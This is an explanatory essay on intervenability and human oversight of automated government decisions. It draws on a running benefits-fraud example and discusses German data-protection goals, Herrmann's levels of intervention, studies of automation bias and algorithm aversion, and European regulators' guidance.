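A caseworker may foresee that the software will wrongly flag Maria, but this helps Maria only if the system also has intervenability, meaning that somebody can still change the outcome. An agency can give its staff a formal right to override the software but not the time, information or authority to use it.

### A goal from German data protection

The term "intervenability" comes from German data protection, where it is *Intervenierbarkeit*. Since the late 1980s, engineers had designed secure computer systems around availability, integrity and confidentiality. Organisations pursue these goals to protect themselves from attack, but the goals offer little to someone harmed when an organisation uses her data as it planned. Rost (2010), in *Die Neuen Schutzziele* (the new protection goals), presented three more: transparency, unlinkability and intervenability.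 Rost and Bock (2011), in *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals*, described six elementary goals that they meant to apply universally.

Transparency means that the people concerned, the organisation and the regulator can each understand what happens to the data. Unlinkability means that the organisation uses data only for the purpose for which it collected them. *Intervenierbarkeit in sozio-technischen Systemen* (Degeling and Herrmann, 2017) quotes the reasoning behind intervenability from a 2009 article by Rost and Andreas Pfitzmann. Rost and Pfitzmann wanted people to be able to keep a matter open even when they use technology, rather than have the technology settle it. For example, a database that stores only the mailroom's date for Maria's report settles when the report arrived, but adding a field for her objection keeps that question open.

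Germany's federal and state regulators adopted the goals in *The Standard Data Protection Model* (2016), a common method for checking how organisations handle personal data, issued by their joint body, the Conference of the Independent Data Protection Authorities. The model defines intervenability through people's rights to be notified and informed, and to have their data corrected, blocked or erased. To honour these rights, an organisation must be able to intervene at any point from collecting the data to erasing them. The model traces the goals to a 1983 census ruling in which the Federal Constitutional Court established a right to informational self-determination. The current version, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024), adds intervention in automated decisions about individuals. European law gives people a right to such intervention in some cases, and the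 regulators note that this requires a process in which staff can intervene manually to correct a single decision.

Engineers paid little attention to intervenability. Hansen (2015), in *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, explains that it is hard to formalise and measure, and that a prototype cannot demonstrate it because intervenability needs a running system with clear responsibilities. Often the IT system alone cannot provide it. Hansen's example is a home with sensors and cameras that alert a monitoring service if the resident falls and doesn't get up. A switch to turn the cameras off while guests visit would be easy to build, but the system has none because using it would shift liability for a missed fall.

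### Temporary changes to an automated process

Herrmann extended the idea from personal data to the design of AI systems. In 2017 he and Albrecht Schmidt defined an intervention as something a user does to change an automated process temporarily. For example, the driver of a self-parking car pauses it until a group of small children has passed. Herrmann later broadened the definition to include decisions about individual cases. An intervention applies to one case or a fixed period, after which the system carries on as before. The result for the person can still be permanent. If the caseworker lifts Maria's flag, Maria keeps the money, but the software will process the next file the same way as before.

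Herrmann distinguishes this from an emergency stop, which shuts the whole system down. If the agency reacted to Maria's complaint by switching off the fraud software and releasing every payment it had held, it would also pay the 1,600 people whom the software had rightly flagged. Stopping and restarting a system can be expensive, so people avoid it. They may also forget to switch the system back on. Some truck drivers turn off their brake assistant when cars cut in from a slip road, and then drive on without it. Herrmann instead proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it switches back on and signals that it has done so.

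A workaround leaves the system running but bypasses it in a way that nobody planned or permitted. For example, a caseworker who cannot remove the flag on Maria's claim might close the claim and open a new one, knowing that the software ignores claims less than a month old. Maria would get her money, but the agency's records would not show the mistake.

Reconfiguration changes the system permanently and for everyone, for instance by retraining the model or moving the threshold. Herrmann illustrates how this differs from intervention with an office coffee machine. Turning a knob adds water to one cup, and the next person still gets coffee of the usual strength. If the knob changed the setting for good, colleagues would no longer know what to expect.

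This account is narrower than the German regulators' definition, which also covers permanent acts such as erasing a record. It is more useful to a caseworker who has doubts about a file than to a recipient who wants the agency to delete false information about her.

### Six levels of intervention

Herrmann sorts interventions in case-by-case decisions into six levels. His own examples come mostly from warehouses and deliveries, but the levels also fit the benefits agency:

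| Level | What the person does | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the decision for now, and lets the system decide again after a deadline or when new information arrives | The caseworker suspends Maria's flag for two weeks while the mailroom looks for her envelopes |
| 2 | Rejects or modifies the decision in the current case | She lifts the flag, or keeps the payment going and asks Maria for payslips |
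| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | She corrects the dates of two reports, and Maria's score falls from 0.40 to 0.28, below the threshold of 0.30 |
| 4 | Changes parameters or rules to explore what happens in the current case | She tries several corrections and finds that one corrected date would not clear Maria, but two would |
| 5 | Changes parameters or rules for certain types of future case | After a flood in the mailroom, a manager sets the software to ignore lateness in paper reports for three weeks |
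| 6 | Influences several connected cases, aware of the side effects | The caseworker corrects Maria's earnings, knowing that the figure also affects Maria's housing support and her sister's claim |

Higher levels take more mental effort, which, according to Herrmann, depends mainly on how much planning an intervention requires. At level 1, the caseworker only has to decide when the software should resume. At level 4, she has to watch the results and adjust her plan. The manager at level 5 gets no immediate feedback and has to anticipate that three weeks without the lateness rule will let some fraud through.

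Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, not from experiments. He found isolated features that allow intervention, such as the party mode on a heating system, but no interface that offers all the levels. Laboratory tests are also difficult, because people intervene in response to exceptional problems that experimenters can't easily anticipate or reproduce.

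The order of the levels may not match the work each takes in a benefits case. To lift the flag at level 2, the caseworker must judge whether Maria hid income, which could take hours. Correcting a date at level 3 might require only checking a postmark. Herrmann's scale leaves out much of this judgment because he places setting goals and getting oriented before the intervention begins.

The scale does not measure how much authority an intervention requires either. Raising the threshold for Maria alone would also be a level 3 intervention, but it would be unfair to other recipients who score 0.40. Herrmann expects managers to set rules about who may intervene and under what conditions. For example, the agency could let caseworkers suspend flags and correct dates but require a manager's approval for anything that changes a threshold or affects future cases.

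### Who intervenes, when and with what effect

Hansen asks who can intervene in a decision, where, when and how, and says the person concerned, the organisation and the regulator could each do so. Within the organisation, the operator who runs the software and the reviewer who checks its outputs have different powers, so they should be considered separately. What any of these people or bodies can achieve depends on when they intervene.

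Suppose the software flags Maria on 1 March, her payment is due on 8 March and her rent on 15 March.

| Moment | Maria's situation | What an intervention can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 March, before the consequence | She has lost nothing | Pause the decision or override it |
| 8 to 14 March, during the consequence | Her payment is missing, but her rent isn't due yet | Reverse the decision and pay her in time |
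| From 15 March, after the consequence | She is behind with the rent | Pay what the agency owes and compensate her for the harm |

In the first week, the operator can hold back a whole batch of flags if something looks wrong with the data, and the reviewer can override Maria's flag. Maria can do nothing because she doesn't know about the flag. The agency could fix this without changing the model if it wrote to her on 1 March instead of letting her discover the missing payment.

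From 8 March, Maria can ask for a reversal, but she needs someone to contact. Hansen recommends a help desk as a single point of contact, even when several organisations handle the data. The help desk must prove to Maria that it is genuine, and may have to verify her identity, since a stranger could otherwise alter her claim. If the help desk doesn't resolve the problem, she can complain to the regulator, go to court or talk to a journalist. All of these are easier with proof, so Hansen considers providing evidence to everyone involved an engineering task. A dated receipt for each income report would give Maria that evidence.

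Regulators usually intervene later, and they act on the system more than on a single case. Under European law, they can order an organisation to limit which data it uses or the purposes it uses data for. If a regulator banned the use of late reports in fraud scores, the agency could comply quickly only if its software let staff remove that factor. The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore recommends designing systems so that staff can switch off individual functions without affecting the rest.

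Compensation is the weakest of the four effects, because money cannot undo an eviction and may arrive late. Some Robodebt claimants will still be waiting more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### Oversight and contestability

Human oversight means that people watch over a system and take responsibility for what it does. Contestability means that the subject of a decision can challenge it and have it reconsidered. Both depend on intervenability, but an agency can have either one with little intervenability.

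A manager might follow every flag on a dashboard and still be unable to change the system's decisions, because the dashboard has no control for restoring a payment. Herrmann regards the powers to review and to intervene as inseparable because someone who sees something going wrong has to be able to react. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, treats "autonomy and control" as a separate dimension from transparency and reliability.

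Maria might have the right to appeal to an independent tribunal that takes six months. She can contest the decision, but if nobody can restore her payment in the meantime, she may lose her home before she wins the appeal. Conversely, a system is easy to intervene in if a caseworker can lift any flag within a minute, but if Maria has no way to reach the caseworker, she cannot contest anything and gets help only if the caseworker happens to notice her file.

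### Decisions that take effect before anyone can act

Some decisions leave no time for a person to step in. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the examples of boarding a flight, attending an event and entering a gym. If software wrongly turns a passenger away at the gate, the plane may leave before anyone can review the decision.

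The operator can sometimes make the decision earlier. An airline that ran its check at booking would have days to correct a mistake. Where this is impossible, the operator can choose the less harmful default. A gym, for example, can let a member in when the result is doubtful and have staff sort out the membership later. Hospitals have "break-glass" procedures that let a doctor open a normally closed record in an emergency, and the system logs the access. Hansen presents break-glass as a technique for exceptional cases, related to overriding an automated decision by hand.

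A benefits agency has more choice than an airline because its own policy sets the one-week deadline for stopping payments after a flag. If it flags all 6,500 people in one batch and a proper review takes half an hour, the reviews take 3,250 hours. Finishing within the week would require 93 caseworkers, each spending 35 hours on reviews. Ten caseworkers would need a little over nine weeks. The agency could hire more people, flag fewer recipients or keep paying until someone has read the file. If it does none of these, most of the 4,900 honest people it flagged will lose money before anyone reviews their files.

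If the agency keeps paying the flagged people during those weeks, it may never recover the money that goes to the 1,600 who are committing fraud. It can weigh that loss against the harm to the honest recipients, who outnumber the fraudulent ones three to one. With an automatic brake, by contrast, a driver who had to approve each braking manoeuvre would crash, so the useful interventions come beforehand, such as suspending the brake for a short stretch of road.

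### A right of override without information

Suppose Maria's caseworker has plenty of time, but her screen shows only "0.40, flagged" and two buttons, "confirm" and "reject". She has the authority to reject the flag but no basis for deciding whether to. If she rejected half of the 6,500 flags at random, she would restore the payments of about 2,450 honest people and 800 fraudsters.

The AEPD lists what a person needs to know to intervene properly: the individual's data and how the organisation collected them, anything about the context that the system ignored, and the system's capabilities and limits. Even the driver of Herrmann's self-parking car needs some of this knowledge. She can take the wheel if she sees the car heading for the unprotected ground around a tree, but to judge whether it will happen again, she needs to know whether a camera is dirty or the software misread a clear picture.

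Hansen notes that a lack of transparency may itself be a reason to intervene, so people do not always need a full explanation before they act. If the caseworker cannot find out why the software flagged Maria, she has good grounds to suspend the decision until someone tells her, but not yet to clear Maria of fraud. Suspending a decision requires less information than reversing it and does less damage if it turns out to be a mistake. An agency can therefore safely give more people the power to suspend decisions, though they have to know they have it.

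Reviewers who have enough information also need the authority to change the outcome. The AEPD describes a prison officer who handles a prisoner's parole request. The report on the prisoner includes a software prediction of the risk of reoffending, but the officer can't change the prediction or the judge's decision. Reviewers also need time and independence. A person who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute. An organisation can also discourage its staff from disagreeing, for instance by limiting how many decisions they may dispute or because it has invested heavily in the software. Herrmann expects that many employees will dare to reject a result only if their organisation backs them. Experiments have to test whether reviewers who have all this support correct the right decisions.

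### When a system needs constant correction

Herrmann wants interventions to be exceptions. If users have to monitor a system in detail and correct it repeatedly, he considers it more appropriate to replace or reconfigure it. The fraud software already needs repeated correction, because three-quarters of its flags are wrong. If the agency stops payments automatically and relies on caseworkers to restore them, caseworkers who review the flags carefully will usually override the software.

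Repeated interventions can show what is wrong with the system if staff record the reasons for them. If almost everyone who uses the coffee machine adds water, the preset amount is too low. If truck drivers suspend the brake assistant at every slip road, the manufacturer should change how it behaves there. Herrmann applies the same reasoning to fraud detection, arguing that when nearly everyone with a certain characteristic, such as dual citizenship, is wrongly suspected, the organisation should change the system instead of clearing these people one at a time.

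Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency lift 2,000 flags in a year, and 1,400 of their notes mention reports that sat in the mailroom. The agency should then count lateness from the postmark, because correcting the dates file by file would help only recipients whose caseworkers thought to check the envelope.

Override rates can also expose differences between groups. If reviewers corrected every mistake, they would lift 86% of the flags on the casual workers described earlier and 70% of those on other recipients. The gap would lead the agency to the problem with irregular pay.

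A low override rate is harder to interpret. It could mean that the software is accurate, that caseworkers have no time to check its flags, or that they fear their manager. If an agency knows from a random sample that 75% of its flags are wrong, but staff remove only 5% of them, its reviews are missing most of the wrong flags.

Herrmann suggests that developers could use recorded interventions as examples for retraining the model. This could improve the software, but it could also pass on the reviewers' habits. If caseworkers lift flags more readily for recipients who write confident letters, a model trained on their corrections may come to favour characteristics associated with confident writing, such as education. Herrmann mentions the option of requiring a human expert to approve such changes before they take effect. To detect this bias, the expert would have to examine the flags that caseworkers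 kept as well as those they lifted.

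## How well human reviewers correct automated decisions

Rules on automated decisions often rely on a person with the power to override a system to catch its errors. If reviewers do catch them, the benefits agency can safely use software whose flags are mostly wrong, because caseworkers will remove the wrong flags before anyone loses money.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the promise of oversight makes faulty software look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to defend, and avoid responsibility when the tool goes wrong.

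### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads people to act on a system's incorrect advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. A caseworker might confirm Maria's flag despite the postmarks on her envelopes, or ignore signs of undeclared wages in another file because the software did not flag that file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

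Reviewers can also make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice without sufficient reason. Suppose the agency gives three caseworkers the same 200 flagged files. Investigators have already settled these cases and found that half the flags were right.

| Caseworker | Wrong flags lifted, out of 100 | Right flags lifted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 5 |
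| David | 85 | 80 |
| Priya | 80 | 15 |

Anna shows automation bias and David shows algorithm aversion. David catches slightly more errors than Priya, but he would do almost as well by lifting flags without reading the files. Only Priya can tell a wrong flag from a right one. An experiment that measures only how often people follow advice therefore cannot show whether they correct errors.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

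The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to repay.

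The team used the results to train two kinds of model. The generic model graded applicants on their age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans. The fair model left out gender and nationality. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in the two countries each picked one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some saw the fair model's grades and some saw the generic model's. The experimenters told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

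Even when the two grades were furthest apart, the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one and did not rate it as fairer. How much they said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how much they followed it.

| | Average repayment on a loan of 100 | Average sums solved |
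|---|---|---|
| Applicants chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Applicants chosen with the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Applicants the fair model recommended | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Applicants chosen with the generic model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Applicants the generic model recommended | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than choosing at random, and neither model improved their results. They would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, but this comparison probably overstates how well the models perform, because the models were trained on the same 528 applicants.

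Although the professionals followed little of the advice, it still affected whom they chose. Men who decided alone tended to favour women, but men who saw the generic model's grades favoured men. The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the shift was larger among Italian participants. With the fair model, men showed no gender preference, but German participants still disfavoured Italians.

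Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, not automation bias, in a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Aversion did not protect applicants from discrimination, because the professionals discounted fair and discriminatory advice equally.

The experiment gave participants little chance to do better. They received the same facts about applicants as the generic model, so they had no independent information to check it against. The payment scheme also rewarded them for choosing high performers, and the generic model was better at finding those. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants said they were good at judging individual circumstances, which the experiment had not let them do. They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness,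 and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

### Shortlists, cadets and judges

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that AI advice had a much stronger influence on hiring. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 screening tasks. In each task, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers used names and memberships of student and cultural organisations to indicate each candidate's race, and matched the work histories for quality.

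People chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time, whether or not the preference fitted common stereotypes. Under some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor or unimportant.

Since the candidates were about equally qualified, a hurried participant could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie. The 90% figure therefore shows how human review can let discrimination through when each choice looks defensible by itself, but not that people would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's recommendation.

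*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that people distrust AI advice more often than they defer to it. In its experiment, 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI does not flag.

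*Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive risk scores. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes, and the review finds no sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut. It concludes that this should ease fears of automation bias, but calls for studies of whether judges override the scores less over time. A judge who ignores a score avoids its errors without correcting them. If the benefits agency's software stopped payments automatically, a caseworker who ignored it would leave every wrong decision in place.

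### From the laboratory to casework

Some of these differences may come from who takes part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to question the system's advice. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. In the studies that did find bias, such experts showed a much weaker form of it.

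Expertise does not always prevent reviewers from being misled by incorrect suggestions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and incorrect recommendations with simple, readable explanations made their choices worse.

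Laboratory experiments are good for showing that advice causes people to change their decisions, because experimenters know the right answers and can assign good and bad advice at random. They are much less informative about how often caseworkers would follow bad advice. It should help that caseworkers know the benefit rules, can telephone the claimant and may have to answer for the decision. But they also read flags all day for months, perhaps under a manager who counts closed files. A half-hour experiment cannot reproduce these conditions, so the error rate it measures could be higher or lower than the rate among caseworkers.

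The best evidence from casework, a randomised trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), is more encouraging. The trial covered 4,681 children whom callers had reported to an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers had to decide within minutes which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

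Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families than before. The share of investigations in which staff found an injury rose from 6% to about 11%. The teams were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score, so they were not simply following it. Their discussion notes suggest that they focused more on what the score left out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

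Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the algorithm would have done alone. They simulated that comparison because letting the algorithm decide would have been neither legal nor practical. The trial measured whether the tool improved the social workers' decisions, not how many of the tool's errors they caught. These workers made the decision themselves and knew what the caller had just reported, which the algorithm did not. A caseworker who sees only the software's data and has to approve or reject a finished decision is in a much weaker position to catch errors.

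### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The EDPS argues that organisations expect too much of the people who check automated decisions. Its 2025 analysis sets out a series of mistaken assumptions and illustrates them with real systems:

| Assumption | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Staff can override the system | Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. |
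| Staff know what to do with the output | Judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scored the risk of severe partner violence. |
| Staff will make up for the system's faults | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. |
| Staff want to correct errors | Targets in the Robodebt scheme rewarded staff for the number of debt notices rather than their accuracy. |

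The EDPS chose these cases as illustrations, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. It also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. A low override rate like this could mean that the system was usually right or that the officers seldom questioned it.

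The EDPS also quotes a more general objection from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation. An organisation automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is working properly. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Checking is more feasible in benefit fraud cases, where a caseworker can obtain payslips that the software did not have, but this takes far longer than reading a score.

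### The 2026 checklist and the Dutch guidance

In May 2026 the EDPS published a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its measures include the following:

- Staff who suspect a systemic fault can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.
- Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing.
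- More than one person independently checks decisions with legal or other serious effects, and a set procedure resolves disagreements.
- The organisation regularly plants test errors and measures how accurately and quickly staff respond.
- The organisation records and analyses every override, and audits a sample of decisions.

A caseworker who finds the same mailroom error in five files in one morning could also protect the people whose files her colleagues are handling if she had the power to halt the system.

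Unlike override records, planted errors let the agency measure how accurately caseworkers review flags, because it knows the right answer to each planted case. It should plant correct flags as well as wrong ones, or David will look like its best reviewer. The agency can then apply the results to the software's 6,500 flags, of which 4,900 are wrong. If every caseworker performed like Anna, 4,410 honest recipients would remain flagged. If they all performed like Priya, 980 would remain flagged, but the agency would also clear 240 people who had committed fraud.

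A second reviewer could reduce the number of honest people who stay flagged, but reviews would take twice as many hours. Suppose two caseworkers as good as Priya read every file and the agency lifts a flag if either of them objects. Each misses 20% of wrong flags, so if their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%, or 196 people. But each wrongly lifts 15% of correct flags, so between them they would lift 1 − 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 28% of correct flags, clearing about 444 fraudsters.

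This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, which is doubtful. Two caseworkers who have the same training and see the same score may well miss the same errors. In the worst case, the second reviewer would catch nothing that the first had missed. The EDPS suggests that reviewers can work in parallel without knowing each other's decisions. This prevents one from copying the other but does not remove the score's influence on both.

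The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. The draft had four chapters, on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, and distinguished substantive from symbolic oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025). The final guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

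Under this requirement, Maria's caseworker would have to ask why the four reports were late, not only confirm that the software counted them correctly. The requirement fits the evidence fairly well, since the social workers in the child protection trial had information that the algorithm lacked, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such information.

### Which measures have experimental support

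The authorities based their recommendations on a mixture of research and judgement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) names existing guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and the knowledge of its own staff as the basis of the draft. The main measures have quite different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
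| Training on cases where the system failed | Experiments found that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias |
| Making a judgement before seeing the output | Some support from research on radiology |
| Explaining the output to reviewers | Mixed results |
| Deciding as a group | Suggestive results from child protection, where workers were not assigned to teams at random |
| Limiting workload | Research links workload and time pressure to automation bias, but does not establish a safe limit |
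| Planting test errors | Experience in airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images |
| Checking by a second person | Mostly judgement, drawing on practice in aviation and medicine |
| Authority to halt the system, and override records | Judgement and past failures |

Explanations have helped in some experiments, particularly when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had a reason to be accurate. In others, perhaps including the false-trust experiment, explanations made people rely too much on the system.

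Wilson and colleagues tested another possible remedy. Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they read the résumés. This led them to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job 13% more often. The result is promising, but it comes from a single experiment and does not show whether the effect would last through a year of screening.

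Practice alone may not teach reviewers to disregard poor recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to do so, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Caseworkers usually have less chance to learn than those participants, because nobody tells them which of the flags they confirmed were wrong.

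Measures that rest on judgement rather than trials may still be worthwhile. It would be strange to demand a randomised trial before letting staff stop a system that is plainly malfunctioning. Asking for trial evidence is more reasonable for workload limits and second reviewers, because they are expensive and an agency could instead spend the money on better software or on reducing the number of flags.

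### Whether bad design explains the failures

Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from bad design. They argue that the performance of an untrained caseworker with two minutes per file and a manager who dislikes overrides does not show what proper review could achieve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight first as a problem of organisation and then of interfaces. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, train on cases where it was wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for slowing down the work.

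Green's claim that people cannot perform oversight is too strong if it covers every arrangement of people and software. In the Polish job centres, managers sometimes forbade the corrections that advisers were supposed to make, so those corrections were prevented by management rather than by the advisers' lack of ability. In the child protection trial, experienced staff with their own information made better use of a score than pessimists about oversight would usually expect.

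The reply explains less about the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Its participants were professionals who could reject any recommendation, and the experimenters had told them about the model's bias, but they still followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. A defender of human review could plausibly say that they needed feedback, better guidance and information of their own, but would have to specify the good design beforehand and then test it. Otherwise, every failure could be blamed on bad design, and no result could count against human review.

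A review that gathers payslips, checks postmarks and consults a second caseworker is also expensive, because it is close to a full investigation. The agency could afford that for some files, but the software would then do little more than choose which files to investigate, and most of the expected savings in staff time would disappear. In its checklist, the EDPS agrees with Herrmann that an organisation should fix a system that needs constant correction, and adds that this should happen before the system goes into production.

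Better review also does not answer Green's second objection, because an agency can cite its trained and rested caseworkers as a reason to keep software that it should replace. He therefore proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, and the public would have to review and approve the case. The benefits agency could gather part of that evidence in a few weeks by testing its caseworkers on settled files. If they lifted only 10 of every 100 wrong flags despite good training and enough time, the agency could not honestly cite their review as a reason to let the software stop payments.

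## How the five properties together determine risk

Suppose the agency tests its caseworkers and finds that they miss many of the wrong flags. It might respond by sending every flagged recipient a full and accurate explanation, so that people like Maria can spot the errors themselves. A short argument shows why this may not be enough:

1. The risk to a decision subject depends on how often the system wrongly decides against people, how severe the consequence is, whether anyone notices an error, and whether anyone undoes it in time.
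2. Explainability mainly helps people notice errors.
3. Noticing errors does not by itself make them rarer or less severe, and it does not undo them.
4. A system that fully explains every decision can therefore still be high-risk.

"High-risk" here means likely to do serious harm, and does not refer to the legal category of that name.

A simple formula shows how the factors combine. Let *w* be the probability that the system wrongly decides against a person, and *h* the harm if the error stands. Let *n* be the probability that someone notices the error, and *u* the probability that a noticed error is one somebody undoes in time. If errors undone in time do no harm, then

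Risk = *w* × *h* × (1 − *n* × *u*)

Suppose good explanations raise the share of errors that people notice from 20% to 100%. The harm that remains, as a share of what the errors would do if nobody corrected any, depends on how often the organisation acts in time:

| | People notice 20% of errors | People notice all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation undoes 10% of noticed errors in time | 98% of the harm remains | 90% remains |
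| Organisation undoes 90% of noticed errors in time | 82% remains | 10% remains |

Perfect explanations remove less than a tenth of the harm in the slow organisation and most of it in the quick one. But a quick help desk also achieves little if people notice only a fifth of the errors. The formula is crude because the factors affect one another. For example, someone who has lost her rent money will look harder for the error than someone who has to fill in a form.

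The second premise needs a qualification. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) argues that explanations help to correct errors as well as to find them. Maria might accept that the agency logged four reports late, but object to counting lateness from the mailroom's date. To make that objection, she has to know the reasoning, which her data alone would not reveal. Developers who know why a model fails may also be able to repair it, which would make errors rarer. Buijsman concedes that this hope of repair may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a model's behaviour besides retraining it.

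Explainability can therefore raise *u* and eventually lower *w*, but the conclusion still holds because both effects depend on someone acting on the explanation. Even an excellent objection from Maria will not help her pay her rent if no one reviews it until June.

### What each property changes

Each property affects some of the four factors more than others, and a system can have any one of them while lacking another:

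| Property | Main effect on risk | A system that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People notice more errors | The agency stops payments whenever a letter comes back undelivered, and tells people so. The reason is clear, but most of them have only moved house. |
| Plausibility | People notice errors that look odd, and may miss those that look sensible | A rule that flags owners of expensive cars sounds reasonable but finds little fraud. |
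| Reliability | Errors become rarer | A neural network makes few mistakes, but nobody can say why it flagged a particular person. |
| Predictability | Staff know where to look for errors, and recipients can avoid some flags | Everyone knows the deadline for a claim, but nobody can reopen a claim that missed it. |
| Intervenability | People can undo errors in time | A lottery picks whom to flag, and a help desk restores payments the same day. |

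The severity of the consequence depends mostly on what the agency does after a flag, and on the recipient's savings, health and family. None of the five properties determines it, though predictability can reduce it, because a person who learns in January that her payment will stop in March has time to borrow or save. The agency could reduce the severity much more directly by asking for payslips before it stops a payment.

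### Twelve weeks without a payment

The benefits agency's software flags 4,900 honest recipients and 1,600 who have committed fraud. Suppose the agency immediately stops paying all 6,500 people and reviews each case after 12 weeks. The honest recipients then miss 4,900 × 12 = 58,800 weekly payments.

A perfect explanation in every letter would leave that figure at 58,800 if nobody reads the replies before week 12. Other changes would reduce it:

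| Policy | Person-weeks honest recipients go without | Person-weeks paid to people who committed fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, review after 12 weeks | 58,800 | 0 |
| The same, with half as many wrong flags | 29,400 | 0 |
| The same, with reviews after 6 weeks | 29,400 | 0 |
| Allow 4 weeks to respond before stopping, review the rest after 12 | 7,840 | 6,400 |
| Keep paying until the review | 0 | 19,200 |

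Halving the false-flag rate and halving the wait help honest recipients equally, but the first is a job for developers and the second for whoever hires caseworkers. For the fourth policy, we assume that four in five honest recipients clear themselves within the four weeks, so 980 people lose eight payments each. A good explanation matters a great deal here because it tells people what to send in.

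If the agency prefers to stop payments immediately rather than continue them until the review, it accepts that honest people will lose 58,800 weeks of payments in order to prevent 19,200 weeks of payments to people who committed fraud. It must consider a week's payment to someone who committed fraud more than three times as bad as a week without payment for someone honest. That ratio is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of right ones. Faster reviews reduce both totals without changing the ratio, but a more reliable model lowers it.

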